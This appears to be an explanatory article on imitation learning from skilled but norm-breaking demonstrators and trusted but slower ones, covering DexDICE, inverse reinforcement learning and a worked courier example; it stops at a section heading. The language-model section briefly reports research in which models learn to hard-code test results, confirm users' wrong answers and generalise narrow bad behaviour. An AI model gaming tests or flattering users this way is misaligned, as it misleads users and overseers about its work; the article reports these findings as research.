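# Learning skill from some demonstrators and values from others

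## The problem of two sources

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from records of others doing it. This suits tasks that many people can perform but nobody can fully specify, such as driving, controlling a robot arm or writing a persuasive reply. The people or systems recorded are called demonstrators. A learner that copies them picks up their faults along with their skill, and the most skilled demonstrators often behave in ways nobody wants reproduced. For example, fast drivers break speed limits, and some very persuasive writers are abusive.

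A developer may have two sets of demonstrations. The skilled set is large and shows the task done well, but its demonstrators may break norms. The trusted set is small and shows conduct the developer endorses, but its demonstrators may be slower or less able. The problem is to train a learner that performs as well as the skilled demonstrators while behaving as the trusted ones do.

Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) study the robotics version in *DexDICE*, which they call dual-expert imitation learning. They argue that a single expert rarely supplies demonstrations that are both safe and high-performing. They also see a practical advantage in keeping the two sources apart, because when a speed limit or a no-go zone changes, the developer has to replace or relabel only the safe demonstrations.

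### Basic concepts

A policy gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each situation s. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions. Training minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs of situation and action, which penalises the policy for giving a low probability to what the demonstrator did. For a situation that recurs often in the records, this average is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the recorded frequencies. A cloned policy therefore reproduces both good and bad habits in proportion to how often they occur.

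A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for better actions. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers the reward function that the demonstrator seems to pursue. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, developed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 and later refined it with Andrew Ng, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020).

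### A courier with three routes

Suppose a delivery company wants to train a routing system on its couriers' records. Every run offers the same three routes. Route A is slow and legal, B is fast and legal, and C is the fastest but illegal.

| Route | Trusted couriers | Skilled couriers | Clone of 90 skilled and 10 trusted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (slow, legal) | 90% | 5% | 13.5% |
| B (fast, legal) | 10% | 25% | 23.5% |
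| C (fastest, illegal) | 0% | 70% | 63% |

The last column is a weighted average: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5% for A, 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 10% = 23.5% for B, and 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 0% = 63% for C, so this clone breaks the law on nearly two runs in three. Cloning the trusted runs alone gives A 90% of the time, which is legal but slow. The company wants mostly B, which the first clone chooses on only 23.5% of runs and the second on 10%.

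Changing the proportions does not help. Seo and colleagues note that demonstrations from several policies amount to demonstrations from one blended policy, and here the blend's share of B lies between 10% and 25% whatever the weights. Pooling yields the most B when it copies the skilled couriers alone, but that also yields 70% C. Pooling also discards the record of who took which route, and a better method would need that record. Skilled couriers choose B over A by five to one, while trusted couriers sometimes take B and never take C.

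The small size of the trusted set is a separate problem. If trusted couriers take B one time in ten, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that ten of their runs contain no B. In that case, nothing in the trusted records would distinguish B from C.

Many methods for combining two such sets need a measure of how far apart they are, usually the KL divergence. For probability distributions P and Q, this is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when P and Q are equal, and it grows as P puts more weight on outcomes that are unlikely under Q. Its value depends on which distribution is P and which is Q. With the trusted couriers as P and the skilled ones as Q, it is 0.9 log(0.90/0.05) + 0.1 log(0.10/0.25), or about 2.5 with natural logarithms. With the two swapped, it is infinite, because the skilled couriers take a route that the trusted couriers never take.

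### Robots, cars and the limits of choosing by skill

Seo and colleagues found the slow clone on real hardware. One operator steered a mobile robot past obstacles with a joystick and recorded, among other runs, ten fast ones and ten cautious ones. A policy cloned from the cautious runs alone took 36 seconds on average to reach the goal, while the other methods they tried took 16 to 17. It was not especially safe either, although it had only careful driving to copy. It reached the goal without a collision in eight of ten trials and spent 3.8% of its time too close to an obstacle. A learner with too little skill can break norms by accident, and a likely reason here is a known weakness of behavioural cloning. A small error carries the robot into a situation the demonstrator never got into, where it has nothing to imitate, and the errors compound.

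Tesla's driver-assistance software is a commercial example of learning from many demonstrators. Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 on a live stream in August 2023 and said that it learns from video of people driving, with no line of code telling the car to stop at a stop sign. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that at one intersection the car slowed at the sign but rolled over the painted marker without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who headed the software team, said that Tesla's data showed only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said the company had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

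Tesla was selective about which customer driving it copied. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from a biography of Musk in which human labellers grade the driving clips, looking for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and the company trains only on clips where the driver handled the situation well. But a passenger can give five stars to a driver who rolls through every stop sign. This grading selects for smooth, competent driving and may do little to remove norm violations, particularly those that nearly everybody commits.

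In October 2025 the US road-safety agency opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after reports of traffic violations, including driving through red lights (Carrier Management, 2025). A year later, US regulators were examining whether Tesla's driverless taxis speed near schools (Claims Journal, *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones*, 2026). Imitation is one possible explanation for such behaviour, but a car can also run a red light because its cameras missed it.

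Researchers have long studied how to learn from demonstrators of uneven ability, and their methods might be useful here. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) argue that standard algorithms treat all demonstrators alike and so learn the weaknesses of the worse ones. Their model gives each demonstrator an expertise level ρ between 0 and 1 in each situation. When actions come from a fixed list, it assumes that the demonstrator's policy is ρ times the optimal policy plus (1 − ρ) times a uniformly random one. They estimate the optimal policy and the expertise levels together. Their method beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included chess endgames.

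In this model a demonstrator can depart from the optimum only by being more random, so the model cannot represent one who is skilled and breaks rules. When the model is fitted to the hundred courier runs, the 90 skilled runs dominate, and the best fit is an "optimal" policy that takes C at least 70% of the time. The trusted couriers, who lean towards A, get an expertise level of about zero, which means the model treats their obedience to the law as incompetence.

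*Learning from Diverse Experts* (Yang, 2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to experts with different preferences, using a network to predict the preferences behind a given demonstration. This is closer to the couriers' situation, but a developer who learns that a courier puts speed above legality must still decide, on other grounds, whether to copy that courier.

### What the violation does for the demonstrator

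How much performance a learner must give up in order to behave well depends on how the violation relates to the skill.

An incidental violation contributes nothing to the demonstrator's skill, as when someone is good at a task and also happens to be rude. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) may have assembled data of this kind for *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on about 24,000 replies that were both persuasive and toxic, taken from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. When they trained the model in a way that reduced its toxicity, its persuasiveness score rose slightly. But another language model assigned the scores, and they suggest that it may simply rate less toxic replies as more persuasive. Human readers might react differently.

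An instrumental violation improves performance. Route C is faster because it involves breaking the law, so a courier who gives it up arrives later, and no training method can recover that time. But the skilled couriers' use of route B involves no violation, so a learner can keep it and lose only the difference in time between B and C.

A violation is constitutive when the skill consists in breaking the norm. A pickpocket has real dexterity and a con artist has real insight into people. Parts of these abilities might transfer to honest work, but the whole performance cannot, because without the theft or the deceit there is no task left to perform.

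Which of these cases applies can depend on how performance is measured. Wichers and colleagues also trained models on programming answers that hard-code the result for the one test in the prompt and fail on other inputs. The cheating is instrumental if performance means passing that test, but if it means writing a working program, the answers show hardly any skill beyond correct syntax and the habit of following instructions. The records don't help a learner that only predicts actions to tell such cases apart, because in each case they show the same capable demonstrators breaking the same norm.

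### What "values" can mean for a learner

Taking values from the trusted set could mean learning a reward function from it. The courier's reward might be minutes saved minus a penalty for breaking the law. The best policy then takes C whenever C saves enough minutes to outweigh the penalty.

Values could also be a set of constraints. The standard formulation, which Seo and colleagues set out, pairs the reward with a non-negative cost function and limits the expected cost a policy may incur. The learner looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that stay within the limit. If illegal driving carries a cost and the limit is zero, C is excluded however fast it is.

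The broadest reading is a general disposition, a tendency that also shows in situations no rule covers. A courier who obeys traffic law out of consideration for others will probably also avoid leaving a parcel out in the rain. Ten runs between the same two addresses are very weak evidence about such a trait, because a courier who obeyed the law out of fear of fines would drive them the same way.

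On any of these readings, behaviour is an imperfect guide to values. The forum post *Data for IRL* points out that people do not always act according to their values, and many of the drivers who roll through stop signs presumably think that drivers ought to stop. Other demonstrators act on values that nobody should adopt. Russell told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that his gut feeling was that programmers could successfully down-weight harmful preferences. He may be right, but somebody first has to identify the harmful ones, and in the two-source problem the evidence for doing so is the trusted set.

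### The problem in language models

A language model is also a policy. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns by behavioural cloning to predict text from a vast number of writers. These writers vary widely in skill and character, and the same person can be a brilliant chemist and write cruel letters. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, which a developer can fill with examples of endorsed conduct. Pretraining text therefore corresponds roughly to the skilled set and fine-tuning data to the trusted set, although much pretraining text is neither skilled nor objectionable.

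The courier arithmetic does not carry over unchanged to language models. The courier clone faces only one situation, so it can only average its demonstrators. Text contains many clues about its author, and a model has to use them to predict accurately. A passage that opens like a pharmacology textbook or a scam will probably continue the same way. A pretrained model therefore learns something closer to many policies, each tied to a context, than to a single policy blended from all authors.

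Suppose the courier records had noted the colour of each courier's uniform, green for trusted and red for skilled. The clone would then take A 90% of the time under green and C 70% of the time under red. This solves the problem of averaging the two groups, but it creates two others. The developer doesn't know which colour the clone will assume when nobody specifies one. And under green the clone still usually takes the slow route, so it doesn't use what it learned about B from the red couriers.

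A model can also learn violations that its fine-tuning data does not contain. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic exchanges in which a user proposes a solution and the model praises it, confirms it and then works through the problem. The user's solution was always correct, but the model learned to confirm wrong solutions too, because the data fitted "agree with the user" just as well as "agree when the user is right". Violations can spread much further, as in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on bad behaviour in one narrow area leads to bad behaviour in many others.

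## What behaviour alone reveals about skill and values

A learner that watches the couriers can observe which routes they take, but not what they want or how competently they pursue it. A courier who always takes the illegal route C may care only about speed and plan well, or may care about the law and not know that C is illegal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation can settle such questions without further assumptions.

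### Planners and rewards

Their model describes a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function R, which ranges from −1 to 1, represents what the person wants. The planner p represents everything that turns wants into actions, including knowledge, foresight, bias and carelessness. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the person's behaviour is π = p(R). A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour if p(R) equals π. Skill is part of the planner and values are part of the reward function, so telling them apart means finding the right pair (p, R) for π.

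Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the person's policy in every situation and how the environment works. Even with this knowledge, the learner can't rule out any reward function from behaviour alone. They prove in Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns π.

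Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the best choice, and two reward functions may favour the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. Watching an optimal person in enough environments can resolve the second ambiguity, but not the one in Theorem 1, because a planner that ignores the reward function can reproduce any behaviour in any number of environments.

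Suppose a courier takes C on every run. All six explanations below fit this behaviour perfectly, but a learner that adopted the courier's wants under one explanation and pursued them well would act very differently depending on which explanation it chose.

| What the courier wants | How the courier plans | Best route for those wants |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Picks the best route | C |
| Speed within the law | Does not know that C is illegal | B |
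| Slowness | Picks the worst route by their own lights | A |
| Nothing (0 for every route) | Takes C regardless | Any |
| To take C (1 for C, 0 otherwise) | Picks the highest immediate reward | C |
| To avoid C (−1 for C, 0 otherwise) | Picks the lowest immediate reward | A or B |

The last three rows are the degenerate pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct, and the same method works for any policy. One half of each pair contains a copy of the behaviour.

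### How much a wrong guess can cost

The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is V*(R) − V(π, R), where V*(R) is the most total reward any policy could collect under R and V(π, R) is the total that π collects. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy a learner follows, some reward function gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

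Let D be the largest possible regret, and let σ be a policy with regret D under some reward function R. If the learner follows π, its regret under R is V*(R) − V(π, R). Reversing the reward to −R flips the sign of every policy's value, so the learner's regret under −R is at least V(π, R) − V(σ, R). These two regrets sum to at least V*(R) − V(σ, R), which is D, so the learner's regret is at least D/2 under R or −R.

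With three routes and rewards between −1 and 1, D is 2. A learner that always takes the same route could lose the full 2, since that route might be worth −1 and another +1. Choosing at random among the three lowers the worst-case loss to 4/3, which is still much more than the learner would lose if it knew what the courier wants.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the theories that fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R in any compatible pair yields the policy in one easy step, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a short program can also build each degenerate pair from the policy, so the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, at least in programming languages where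 operations such as negation and taking a maximum are short. They also sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem.

If a developer banned the degenerate pairs by hand, the reversed pair would remain. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives exactly the policy that p gives for R, and the new pair adds only two minus signs. If "wants speed and plans well" is a simple explanation of the courier, "wants slowness and plans as badly as possible" is about as simple. A strict rule would still select the shorter explanation, but the two differ by only a few symbols, and which is shorter might depend on whether the language has a shorter word for minutes saved or minutes spent.

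The paper also conjectures that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to record the size of every human bias. For instance, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, so the pair has to include someone's judgement about that too. This part of the argument seems weaker, because it shows that the reasonable pair is complex but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. If human actions do come from something like wants and flawed planning, the reasonable pair could be the shortest way to generate them, though the problem of the reversed reward would remain.

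Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs beliefs it cannot get from observation, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. People evidently share many of them, since people often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

Looking inside the demonstrator might help. In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are opposites, but the action is the same. If Alice were a program, one version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it was below one half. A reader could tell the two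 versions apart from the code, but only if they already knew that the variables mean what their names suggest.

### The label "trusted" as an assumption

In the two-source problem, the developer adds information to the observations by marking some demonstrators as trusted. How much this reveals about skill and values depends on what the mark means.

Trusting demonstrators for their values could mean assuming that they have good aims and pursue them fairly competently. That rules out the reversed pair, because a fairly competent planner does not choose the worst option. But the learner must then read their lack of skill as a preference, as the calculation below shows. A more cautious interpretation is that whatever trusted demonstrators do is permitted. This needs no theory of how they plan, but it also permits all their mistakes. Suppose a trusted courier strays onto C by accident once in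 200 runs. The chance of seeing at least one such mistake is about 5% in ten runs and 99% in a thousand, so collecting more trusted data makes the problem worse. The learner could ignore rare actions, but in a small set a rare good choice looks just like a rare mistake.

Omissions are even harder to interpret. Trusted couriers never take route C, either because they regard it as forbidden or because they don't know the way. Both explanations predict no runs on C, so more runs of the same kind don't change the odds between them. There might also be a route D that is fast and legal but requires reversing a van down a narrow lane, which only skilled couriers can do. The trusted couriers' records would then contain neither C nor D. A learner that treats every omission as a prohibition would avoid D, which takes the kind of skill the company wanted it to learn from the skilled couriers, while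 a learner that treats every omission as inability would take C even though it may be forbidden.

Different evidence could break the tie. If C is legal at weekends and trusted couriers use it then, they evidently know the way. A developer can also ask for more demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot requests extra demonstrations in which people attend to aspects of the task that their first demonstrations neglected. The robot then treats those people as highly rational about the requested aspects and less so about the rest, while assuming that the same reward function explains both sets of demonstrations. A company could ask its trusted couriers for their fastest legal run. This would probably produce more demonstrations of route B, but couriers who can't reverse down the lane still couldn't demonstrate D.

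### Assuming that the demonstrator is rational

Inverse reinforcement learning works in many applications, and the usual explanation is that it assumes a planner instead of inferring one. The overview *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Ng and Russell originally chose among the possible rewards by looking for one under which the expert beats every alternative policy by a margin. Many later methods assume noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βR), where β measures how reliably the person picks better actions.

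For a single choice, this makes the difference in reward between two actions equal to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, divided by β. Skilled couriers take A, B and C on 5%, 25% and 70% of runs. With β = 1, they therefore value C over B by log(70/25), or about 1.0, and B over A by log 5, or about 1.6. These estimates seem sensible. Trusted couriers take A on 90% of runs and B on 10%, so the same formula implies that they value A over B by about 2.2. If they take A because they know B less well, that figure reflects their ignorance rather than a preference for slow driving. If β were negative, all these preferences would reverse, so assuming that β is positive is itself normative, though few people would dispute it.

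*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found, in tests on simple simulated problems, that a learner might be able to work out the biases from data if the learned planner stays close to an optimal one. Armstrong and Mindermann would presumably accept this compromise, since "close to optimal" is the kind of assumption they call for.

Observing several demonstrators can narrow down the reward further. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that each expert is optimal apart from a preference for varied actions. One such expert leaves the reward undetermined by one free number per situation. If two experts share a reward but act in environments that work differently, or discount the future at different rates, each expert's policy gives its own formula for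 that reward. Setting the formulas equal produces a system of linear equations, and Rolland and colleagues prove an exact condition under which its solution fixes the reward up to a constant. They also prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if the environment contains something like weather, which people's actions don't affect. A learner may still recover enough to act well in a new environment.

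These theorems hold only if the experts share the same reward. The skilled couriers and the trusted couriers apparently don't, or at least the developer can't assume they do. A learner that assumed a shared reward would have to explain obedience to the law as a difference in patience or circumstances, or it would find no solution.

Less capable experts can help too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) starts with one expert known to be optimal and adds others, each with a known limit ξ on how far they fall short. When a weaker expert chooses a different action from the optimal expert, the difference in reward can't exceed ξ. The weaker expert is informative only where the two behave differently, and most informative when ξ is small.

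For example, suppose a skilled courier always takes route C and a trusted one always takes route A. If the developer names the skilled courier as optimal, C is the best route and A is at most ξ worse. If the developer names the trusted courier, A is best and C is at most ξ worse. The records are identical in both cases, so the ranking comes entirely from the developer's choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies the harder case in which no demonstrator is optimal.

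### Inferring who is good from the demonstrations

Some methods try to infer from the demonstrations alone which demonstrators are worth copying. ILEED, an expertise model by Beliaev and colleagues, improved the final reward by 7% on average over competing methods. In one test, only one of ten simulated demonstrators was competent, and the other nine acted almost entirely at random. On an obstacle-avoidance task, ILEED scored 0.91 and behavioural cloning scored 0.18.

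ILEED can find a lone expert among many bad couriers when the bad couriers' errors are random, because random errors don't agree with each other. Couriers who mostly take C do agree, so the model treats C as the best route even if a few good couriers choose another. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that a single expertise level is a simple model of how people fall short.

Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) call estimating expertise without labels "an inherently ill-posed problem" in *Learning to Discern*. Their method, L2D, cuts a small set of human-graded demonstrations into segments and trains a network to score segments from better demonstrations above those from worse ones. It then uses the scores to pick whole demonstrations from an ungraded set. They tested it on a simulated robot arm fitting a square nut onto a rod, with 150 graded and 150 ungraded demonstrations from the same six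 operators. L2D found 43 of the 50 best ungraded demonstrations. A policy trained on its selection and the best graded demonstrations succeeded 66% of the time, the same as with a perfect selection and better than ILEED's 54%. When the ungraded demonstrations came from new operators, L2D still found 39 of the 50 best.

The grades described how well the operators executed the task, so a skilled courier on route C would get top marks. Grading for conduct instead would be an obvious improvement and would supply the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann ask for. But if every law-abiding run in the graded set is slow and every illegal one is fast, the grades are consistent with a dislike of either illegality or speed, so the set needs some fast legal runs. L2D also discards whole demonstrations, so it might throw away an hour of excellent driving because of one rolled stop sign.

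Another approach gives the demonstrators separate rewards that share a component. *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) defines the reward for each strategy i as R₀ + αᵢR̃ᵢ, where R₀ is the shared task reward, R̃ᵢ is specific to the strategy and αᵢ is a weight. Training penalises large values of R̃ᵢ, which pushes whatever the strategies have in common into R₀. To learn what better performance would look like, the method, REPRESENT, also adds random noise to imitations of the demonstrators, on the assumption that more noise means worse performance. On a simulated running robot, a policy trained on R₀ alone scored nearly three times the demonstrators' average. The main experiments used two strategies, one test used three, and all were run in simulation.

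If all the strategies include the same violation, REPRESENT should put it in the shared reward, R₀. Treating trusted couriers as one strategy and skilled couriers as another looks more promising, because delivering the parcel would go into R₀ and law-breaking into the skilled couriers' own part. But their speed would probably go there too, since it also distinguishes them from the trusted couriers, so dropping that part would remove the skill along with the violation.

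In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) explicitly model each teacher's values as a random perturbation of one underlying reward function, and assume that each teacher acts optimally for their own perturbed version. They compare this with the philosopher John Rawls's analogy between morality and language, in which people share a moral grammar but apply it imperfectly. Under these assumptions, common algorithms that match the teachers' average behaviour do about as well as picking a teacher at random. In the worst case no algorithm can do better, even with infinitely many teachers, because two different underlying rewards can produce exactly the same mixture of behaviour.

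A learner can sometimes do better than the worst case. The researchers also built an algorithm for problems with a single situation and tested it on 500 simulated teachers choosing among three options. The best option was balanced between two features, and the others were each strong in one. Most teachers overvalued one of the features and chose an extreme option, but the algorithm still identified the balanced option every time over a wide range of settings. So a learner can correct a mistake that most of its teachers make, if their errors scatter around the right answer in a known way.

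Skilled couriers who all disregard the same law don't scatter like that. Their shared disregard shifts the centre, and the algorithm would mistake the shifted centre for the underlying reward. Noothigattu and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that learning from people whose values do not centre on "a reasonable moral system" may lead to undesirable behaviour, and that developers must consider whom they choose as teachers.

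## Combining careful and high-performing demonstrators

In dual-expert imitation learning, the developer assumes that the trusted demonstrators show what a learner may do and that the skilled demonstrators show what good performance looks like. Behaviour alone cannot reveal this. Seo and colleagues introduced this version of the problem and a method for solving it called DexDICE. The method needs no reward function and no theory of why anyone acted as they did, so it avoids most of the ambiguities that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The trusted demonstrators' omissions are still ambiguous, and DexDICE resolves this in the strictest way, by treating everything they never do as forbidden.

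### Three sets of demonstrations

Seo and colleagues call the trusted set "safe" and the skilled set "performant". They add a third, much larger set, which is unlabelled, includes the other two, and mixes good, bad, safe and unsafe behaviour. The learner cannot practise the task, so it relies on this third set to learn what each action leads to.

In a task with many steps, a policy affects which situations arise as well as what happens in them. DexDICE therefore compares behaviours by a distribution d(s, a), roughly the share of time spent taking action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less. It looks for the policy whose distribution d minimises

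KL(d ‖ skilled), subject to d(s, a) = 0 wherever trusted(s, a) = 0.

The support of a distribution is the set of pairs with positive probability, so the condition on the right is a support constraint. The trusted set determines which pairs the policy may use, and the skilled set determines how often it uses them.

The objective also rules out anything the skilled demonstrators never do, because doing it would make the KL divergence infinite. The policy therefore has to stay within pairs that both groups show, and the problem has a solution only if some policy can do that from start to finish, which is called the overlap condition. A policy can meet this condition even if no single demonstrated run is both fast and legal, because it can join the first half of one run to the second half of another.

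If the two groups have nothing in common, every permitted policy is infinitely far from the skilled set, so the objective can't rank them. A finite measure of distance would rank them, but Seo and colleagues point out that the resulting policy could not meaningfully imitate the skilled demonstrators. If the trusted set contains every possible action, it excludes nothing.

### Why a penalty copies slowness

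A more familiar way to use the trusted set is to penalise the policy for departing from it. For the couriers, each run is a single choice, so d is just three route probabilities. Suppose the learner minimises KL(d ‖ skilled) + KL(d ‖ trusted). Writing s(x) and t(x) for the skilled and trusted probabilities of route x, the sum is

Σ d(x) [2 log d(x) − log s(x)t(x)] = 2 Σ d(x) log [d(x) / √(s(x)t(x))].

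This is smallest when d(x) is proportional to √(s(x)t(x)). The square root is √(0.05 × 0.90) = 0.212 for A, √(0.25 × 0.10) = 0.158 for B, and zero for C. Dividing by the total of 0.370 gives probabilities of 57% for A and 43% for B. The learner obeys the law but still usually takes the slow route, because the trusted couriers do.

The support constraint rules out C because the trusted couriers never take it. Among policies that use only A and B, the one closest to the skilled couriers' policy keeps their one-to-five ratio of A to B, so it takes A 0.05/0.30 = 17% of the time and B 0.25/0.30 = 83%. The trusted couriers take B only one time in ten, but that doesn't change these percentages.

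A smaller penalty works nearly as well as the support constraint only if the trusted probability of C is exactly zero. In that case, counting the second divergence a tenth as much as the first gives A 22% and B 78%. The last column below shows the result if trusted couriers take C once in 1,000 runs, or if the learner's estimate of their behaviour is off by that much.

| Rule | Trusted couriers never take C | Trusted couriers take C once in 1,000 runs |
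|---|---|---|
| Penalty with weight 1 | A 57%, B 43%, C 0% | A 53%, B 40%, C 7% |
| Penalty with weight 0.1 | A 22%, B 78%, C 0% | A 10%, B 34%, C 57% |
| Support constraint that ignores anything rarer than 1% | A 17%, B 83%, C 0% | A 17%, B 83%, C 0% |

A heavier penalty makes the learner less likely to break the law but also makes it slower. The support constraint avoids this trade-off if a sensible cutoff exists.

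*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts both rules on one scale. It covers offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards. In its formula, the best policy gives each action a weight of exp(Q/α) × β^(λ/α), where Q is the action's estimated value, β is its probability in the recorded behaviour, α sets how varied the policy should be and λ sets the type of constraint. When λ equals α, the formula amounts to a KL penalty, and an action that is ten times as common in the records as another of equal value gets ten times the weight. When λ is zero, the second factor is 1 for every action, so an action's frequency has no effect. The policy then stays within the support only because it trains on recorded actions.

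Support constraints were introduced in this field for a different reason. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) wanted to keep a learner away from actions missing from its data, because it could badly misestimate the value of those actions. They argued that requiring the learner to match the recorded action probabilities too was overly restrictive. If the recorded behaviour is close to random, a learner that has to resemble it will also behave randomly, even when the data would be enough to learn a strong policy.

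Whether a support constraint helps depends on the data. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, give the example of drivers who nearly all stop at a red light but differ widely in how they merge onto a highway. They built a maze where the recorded behaviour was similarly consistent in narrow hallways but erratic in wide rooms. Two standard methods that kept the policy close to the recorded behaviour got stuck in the rooms, and loosening the constraint made the policies hit the walls in the hallways. A method that approximated a support constraint reached the goal 80% of the time. On a common benchmark without such uneven variation, though, penalties had done better than support constraints. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found existing constraints too conservative and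 proposed one that does not restrict actions inside the support.

The cleanest comparison for the two-expert problem is a small simulation by Seo and colleagues. An agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid with unsafe zones along the diagonal, which is small enough to solve each objective exactly. They varied how well the trusted demonstrator performed and how safely the skilled one behaved, tried a wide range of penalty weights and cutoffs, and kept the best result for each. The support constraint gave high reward with little unsafe behavior throughout. The penalty did worse when the trusted demonstrator performed poorly, even with its weight tuned.

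### How DexDICE finds a policy

In realistic tasks, situations and actions are continuous and the learner has only samples, so it can't look up whether a trusted demonstrator ever took a particular action in a particular situation. DexDICE estimates this with two discriminators, which are networks trained to tell two kinds of data apart. One distinguishes trusted situation-action pairs from unlabelled pairs, and the other distinguishes skilled pairs from unlabelled pairs. If a perfectly trained discriminator outputs C for a pair, that pair is C/(1 − C) times as common in the trusted or skilled set as in the unlabelled set. An output of 0.8 from the first discriminator would mean the pair is four times as common in the trusted set as in the unlabelled set.

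Ideally the first discriminator would compare safe behaviour with unsafe behaviour, but nobody has labelled any behaviour as unsafe. Seo and colleagues assume that the unlabelled set mixes trusted and unsafe behaviour in unknown proportions. If so, the trusted-to-unlabelled ratio ranks pairs in the same order as the trusted-to-unsafe ratio. A cutoff on the first ratio therefore works as well as a cutoff on the second, and nobody needs to know the proportions.

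Suppose the pool of 90 skilled and 10 trusted courier runs serves as the unlabelled set.

| Route | Share of unlabelled set | Trusted ÷ unlabelled | Skilled ÷ unlabelled | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.5% | 6.67 | 0.37 | 1.23 |
| B | 23.5% | 0.43 | 1.06 | 3.55 |
| C | 63% | 0 | 1.11 | 0 |

The developer chooses κ, the share of trusted behaviour that the estimated safe region may leave out. DexDICE then sets the cutoff at the κ-quantile of the trusted pairs' ratios. With κ = 0.01, the cutoff for the couriers is 0.43, so A and B pass and C fails.

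This also gives some protection against mistakes by trusted demonstrators. If they stray onto C once in 200 runs, C makes up 0.5% of the trusted set and has by far the lowest ratio. With κ = 0.01 the cutoff stays at 0.43 and C still fails. But with κ = 0.2 the cutoff rises to 6.67 and B fails too, leaving only the slow route. Of the trusted demonstrators' behaviour, DexDICE first discards whatever they do rarely compared with everyone else. This includes their mistakes, but also the fast legal driving they share with the skilled couriers. A good κ has to be larger than the share of mistakes and no larger than the share of rare good choices, and the developer may not know either share.

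The next step turns the objective into weights on the unlabelled data. Apart from a constant factor, the weight on each pair is

(skilled ÷ unlabelled) × exp(λ × safe + γν(s′) − ν(s)).

Here "safe" is 1 inside the estimated safe region and 0 outside it, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is slightly less than 1. The number λ enforces the support constraint. The function ν enforces consistency over time, because a policy can only spend time in situations that its own earlier actions lead to. It works like an estimate of how promising each situation is, so an action that is safe in itself gets less weight if it leads to a dead end. Minimising over λ and ν is the dual problem, which is convex and replaces the direct search over distributions.

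For a single choice, ν drops out, and each route's weight inside the safe region is its skilled ratio multiplied by a common factor, as in the last column of the table. Outside the region, the weight is also divided by exp(λ), so it approaches zero only as λ grows without limit. With λ = 5, the starting value in the robot experiment described below, route C would still get about 1.5% of runs. Training keeps raising λ as long as any weight remains outside the region.

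Finally, DexDICE trains a policy by weighted behavioural cloning on the unlabelled set, which is ordinary cloning except that each recorded pair counts in proportion to its weight. The weights change the courier shares from 13.5% A, 23.5% B and 63% C to 17% A, 83% B and 0% C. The clone trained earlier on this pool broke the law on nearly two runs in three, but DexDICE can produce the policy the company wants from the same pool because it uses the record of who drove which run.

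### The safety theorem and the deployed policy

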